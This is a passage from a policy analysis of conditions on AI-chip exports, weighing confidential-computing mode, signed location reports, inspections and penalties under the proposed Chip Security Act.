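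A condition that requires only owning chips capable of the mode would be easy to meet, because every H100 would qualify, including one in a server that cannot run the mode. Requiring chips "able to attest with the mode off" would be stricter. With Nvidia's current tools, Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs would meet that requirement and the H200 would not. An export agency could use it to steer new sales toward chips that are easier to check, though the agency would still learn nothing about where they went.

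Signed reports come closest to what export enforcement needs. Fleet Intelligence already collects the identity part from Blackwell GPUs, but the location part would need more work because Nvidia has not shown publicly that a GPU signs the reply when the service estimates location. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles at best, which is enough to tell Malaysia from China but not to tell neighboring data centers apart.

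Keeping the mode on would give a regulator little by itself, and on Blackwell it would do some harm. Fleet Intelligence cannot attest a GPU in the mode, and the cloud provider can no longer see what the GPU is doing. The mode is useful to a regulator mainly for getting a signature from a Hopper GPU, which takes a few minutes, and as the base for approved software.

Requiring the mode would also be expensive compared with random inspections. IAPS's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* estimates that about 70 inspections a month per million AI chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months, if inspectors visited larger sites more often. The inspections would cost about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005 percent of the chips' purchase price, which implies that the chips cost about $50 billion. If the mode reduced the output of those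 million GPUs by 3.9 percent, the average loss in Nvidia's own test, buyers would lose the use of about $2 billion worth of hardware. Neither inspections nor the mode alone would show a regulator what a chip has been computing.

Approved software could provide that evidence. AI labs change their training code constantly, so a regulator could not approve each version. It would have to approve a fixed outer layer that records every job and that the lab's administrators cannot alter, and let the lab change the code that runs inside it.

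Avellar and Grunewald distinguish between verifying a chip's location, its user and its use. None of the four conditions identifies the user. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a GPU in Singapore could be used by an American company or by an intermediary with ties to China.

### A sale happens once

Whoever controls the server can change the mode with one command after export, so an official who checked every GPU at the port would learn only how each one was set at the time.

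Nvidia could ship its GPUs with the mode already on. Owners with no preference might leave it on if their servers supported it. Owners whose servers did not support it would find that the GPU did not work and would turn the mode off, as they would be entitled to. Nvidia could in principle sign firmware that refuses to leave the mode, but a GPU with that firmware would be useless in a server without a suitable processor. The Chip Security Act could not be the basis for requiring this, since it does not direct Commerce to require anything that may hinder a chip's functions.

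A workable condition therefore has to be a continuing duty to report, though the duty can be less intrusive for some purposes than for others. Identity and location reports can follow a published timetable, because an owner who has moved a server from Malaysia to China can't easily bring it back for each quarterly report. Operators of Hopper GPUs could turn on confidential-computing mode for these reports during planned maintenance.

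A rule to keep the mode on would need unpredictable checks. Suppose a regulator challenged each server once a month, at a random time, and allowed an hour for the reply. An operator who was secretly running with the mode off could stop the job, turn on the mode and answer in time, which would be only a nuisance with a single server. But a training run across 1,000 servers would face about 33 challenges a day. Each challenged server would have to answer for itself, because the signed report identifies the chip. The operator could put a spare server into the run in its place, but the run would probably have to restart from its last saved copy each time. Random checks could therefore seriously slow a large training run that broke the rule, but they would do little about small jobs.

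BIS has already tried to attach a condition of this general kind. Under its National Validated End User program, companies had to verify that their chips had not left the destination country to get an authorization, and timing-based location checks were one accepted method, according to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*. The program was part of the AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. In May 2025, just before most of the framework's requirements took effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it. The program is therefore evidence that BIS was willing to write such a condition, but not that it could enforce one. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* warns that monitoring license conditions will require more resources as licensed trade increases.

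### Who would notice a missing report

A late report from a chip will be noticed only if someone is expecting it. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the CSET report, told Tavenner that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller on its way to the user. Nvidia's contract with the server manufacturer does not bind the reseller.

CSET recommends making a single entity responsible for reporting chips that are outside their intended locations. This could be BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties. That entity would have to know where each chip was supposed to be and verify its location, even if the chip changed hands several times. CNAS has proposed requiring that BIS be notified of every export, re-export and change of ownership, which would keep that information current. *Location Verification for AI Chips* also recommends combining location checks with a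 central chip registry.

CSET would also have a third party, certified by BIS, run the landmark servers and the servers that collect the reports, to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia has such a conflict, since it would be reporting its own customers. CAIS Action Fund defends the act partly by arguing that companies would hold the location data and tell the government only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. But in the same defense it quotes White House AI czar David Sacks, who accused companies of turning "a blind eye" to smuggling because it is profitable. If Sacks is right, those companies should not decide which evidence is credible. CSET's arrangement is better on this point, although the third party would still depend on Nvidia to certify the chips' keys.

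CSET advises regulators to let each responsible company choose its form of location verification at first, provided the method is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. After a testing period, BIS could mandate the best approach or keep the choice open. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and ping-based verification currently meet all four criteria. CSET judges that mail-in inspections, which Avellar and Grunewald favor, are not secure enough.

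This advice weighs against requiring the mode. A requirement would fix one technical setting before any testing period, and that setting isn't evidence of location. Under a flexible rule, a Hopper owner could turn on the mode for a timed report or accept an inspector's visit, whichever was cheaper.

### When a chip stops answering

A GPU may stop reporting because it has failed, it is in storage, the network is down, or it is in China. If 1 percent of a million registered GPUs stopped reporting for innocent reasons, that would be 10,000 chips, and the inspection program that IAPS priced would make only 420 visits in six months.

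Inspectors would not need to investigate every chip that stops reporting, because smugglers tend to move whole servers, while breakdowns are scattered. The supercomputing center that Avellar and Grunewald cite replaced fewer than one GPU in 200 in a year, so at a site with 10,000 GPUs, 40 that stopped reporting would look like ordinary breakage, but 2,000 would not.

A reasonable rule would give the owner a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to restore the reports or account for the chips. A dead GPU can't sign anything, so the owner would have to produce the chip itself or a repair record that Nvidia could confirm. Shao (2026), in a law-journal note, criticizes the Chip Security Act for ambiguous language and a lack of enforcement mechanisms. The Act's treatment of missing reports is a good example. The June text provides for reports to BIS when a mechanism fails, after a "reasonable" time for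 repair, but Commerce would have to decide how long that is.

If the explanation did not hold up, an inspection would come next. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the act calls for "periodic" audits, which need not be random. Owners could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived. The criticism is sound, but Commerce could address it in the final rule by requiring audits at short notice. Inspectors should also have the GPUs produce cryptographic signatures on the spot, because smugglers have passed audits with replica servers that don't work (BISI, *AI Chip Smuggling*).

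If an owner refuses entry or fails to produce the chips, the regulator cannot switch them off. The act bars requirements for kill switches and geofences, even for a chip that has reported from the wrong country. CAIS Action Fund stresses that such a chip would keep working as before. The remaining penalties apply to the owner.

The simplest threat is the loss of future supply. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report in November that cloud providers had to join Nvidia's monitoring program to qualify for official partner status, which they could presumably lose if they stopped reporting. The threat is serious for a cloud company that plans to stay in business, because the world's AI computing capacity is growing so fast that the company has to keep buying chips just to keep its share. It matters little to a shell company that a smuggler set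 up for a single purchase.

Nvidia could also withdraw support. It could refuse repairs and replacement parts, but withholding software from particular chips would be harder because it releases drivers for general download. Or it could revoke the GPU's certificate. The GPU would continue to compute but would fail attestation, so nobody could rent it to a customer who insisted on confidential computing. Revocation would be a poor response to a report that was merely late, since a signed report could no longer clear the chip.

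Export law may sometimes leave Nvidia no choice. General Prohibition 10 of the US export regulations bars companies from selling, financing, storing, using or servicing an item if they know that an export violation has occurred in connection with it, as Covington's *Unpacking the BIS Guidance on Chinese AI Chip Use* (2025) explains. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability of a violation. One silent GPU would hardly meet that standard. But if 2,000 went silent and their owner refused an inspection, anyone who knew this would have reason to worry, including a bank that had lent money against the chips or a customer who rented them. According to a commentary from Fudan University, a company whose equipment left its approved location could lose its exemption and face liability under the same prohibition.

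This is the most promising of the penalties because it reaches people who never signed a contract with Nvidia. It would do little against a smuggler whose customers, lenders and repair shops are all in China.

### Honest buyers and smugglers

A rule requiring the mode would shut out servers that can't run it. Even Nvidia's own DGX H100 server has Intel processors one generation older than the oldest on Nvidia's supported list. Regulators could exempt servers already in use and inspect them instead. This would be fair to their owners, but it would exempt much of the Hopper generation, the only one that needs the mode to sign.

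Honest operators would also break the rule by accident, because engineers turn the mode off to find out why their code is slow. Rehman quotes the version of the act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March, in which tampering includes efforts to "disable" a security mechanism. If a license made the mode part of such a mechanism, turning it off for debugging could become a reportable event. A list of permitted reasons for turning off the mode would fix that, but it would also give dishonest operators excuses to use.

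Some data centers have no outside connection. They could meet a duty to report identity by carrying the verifier's random number in and the signed report out by hand, but no one could time a reply delivered that way. CAIS Action Fund answers the same objection to the act by pointing to the act's other options, audits and company statements. A strict requirement to use confidential-computing mode would need similar alternatives.

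Buyers are already complaining about the paperwork. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the reseller International Computer Concepts, told Martin that honest customers in Malaysia who had passed screening and background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance" under the remote-access rule. He worried about "vilifying an entire region" but supported safeguards to weed out bad actors.

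Smugglers would ignore the condition, but their chips would then be missing from a list on which honest owners' chips appeared, which weakens such customers' complaint. Feldgoise told Tavenner that location checks would generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but that nobody should expect enforcement to stop it completely. This answers the complaint against a duty to report, but not against a duty to keep the mode on, because the useful lead is a missing report, and reporting would burden honest owners much less than a year-round slowdown.

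### The H20 dispute

China's internet regulator cited "serious security issues" when it summoned Nvidia on July 31, 2025, over claims that the company could track and disable the H20 (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*).

Nvidia replied within days that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" and that such features would give hackers a way in (*Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips*, Export Compliance Daily, 2025). Paul Triolo, a China technology expert quoted in the comments on Schneier's post, was skeptical of the accusation because the announcement contained little detail.

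The H20 was a strange choice of target because it is a Hopper chip, and Nvidia's tools can't get even a signed statement of identity from it unless its owner turns on confidential-computing mode. The regulator had more reason to be suspicious of American lawmakers' proposals. Foster's first plan, as Reuters described it, included stopping improperly licensed chips from starting up.

CAIS Action Fund answers that the workings of location software would be open, that the owner would control it and that it could not read the owner's data. The 1990s Clipper Chip, by contrast, was an encryption device with a built-in way for the US government to read messages. This is a good distinction, but it probably wouldn't satisfy Beijing. Nvidia would still write and sign the closed firmware beneath the software, so a buyer who suspects Nvidia couldn't settle the matter by reading the software's source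 code. A requirement to keep the mode on could look even worse, since it would make Chinese companies run an American security system they could not examine. Publishing the firmware that handles attestation would help more than another denial.

How much such a condition would matter in China is uncertain, because the Chinese government has been limiting purchases for its own reasons. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland. Beijing had let in some H200s but had not approved large-scale imports.

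### Other suppliers and older chips

Buyers outside China might also prefer chips that come without conditions. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* raises the question of whether measures like those in the Chip Security Act would preserve global trust in American technology.

Much depends on who sets the condition. If Nvidia alone required the mode, a buyer could go to another American chipmaker. If the US government required it of all exporters, the alternative would be a Chinese supplier, and CAIS Action Fund argues that China can't currently meet global demand. It also argues that verification would help American exports, because without it Washington would have to block sales to whole regions where smuggling is a risk. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes a similar bargain, in which companies that adopt security measures get better access to allied and neutral markets.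 That bargain is plausible for a Malaysian cloud company but much less plausible for a Chinese one. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) found that even allowing H200 sales did not appear to be changing China's effort to build its own AI industry.

A rule that specified the mode would also favor Nvidia over competitors whose chips had no equivalent. Regulators could avoid this by specifying the evidence they wanted, such as a fresh signature from a certified key, and letting each chipmaker decide how to provide it.

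A new condition of sale doesn't directly bind the owner of a chip already sold. The owner would become subject to it by re-exporting the chip, asking for support or ordering more. New orders give the seller the most leverage. If the Malaysian neocloud in the earlier example wanted its 1,000 B200s, Nvidia could also require signed reports from its 2,000 older H200s, and the neocloud would have to decide whether the new chips were worth the resets. The condition would still not reach the chips that smugglers have already taken to China, which Epoch AI's median estimate puts at 660,000 H100 equivalents. It would also not reach chips that Chinese firms operating in the United States buy there. BISI reports that these purchases are legal.

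### Customers who might insist on the mode

A customer can enforce the mode more easily than a government can, because the customer has something the operator wants. Suppose a developer runs its model in another company's data center. It sends the model encrypted and keeps the key. When a server starts, software in the confidential virtual machine sends the developer signed evidence from the main processor and the GPU. The developer releases the key only if both pass, so the operator can't decrypt the model with the mode off.

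The server must pass the check again at each restart, so the condition stays in force without inspectors, and a server that doesn't respond has no model to run. Nvidia's Confidential Bare Metal is for developers in roughly this position, and more of them may insist on the mode as they place valuable models in data centers they don't own.

Governments, as customers, could do the same. An agency that rented GPUs to analyze health or tax records could refuse to send the records to any machine that failed attestation. It could put this requirement in a contract without a new law. Protecting its own data would be an ordinary reason to accept the slowdown. A foreign government that had to use an American cloud company might want the mode for the same reason, although it would still have to trust Nvidia.

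These requirements would cover only the machines doing that customer's work, and the operator could leave the mode off everywhere else. The requirements could also remove Blackwell GPUs from Fleet Intelligence's daily attestation. But the developer would have a signed report from each GPU to which it had released a key. An export license could require the developer to pass the chips' identities to BIS, which would not further slow the work of an operator that had already accepted the mode. The developer would also have to time the GPUs' replies to learn where the GPUs were.
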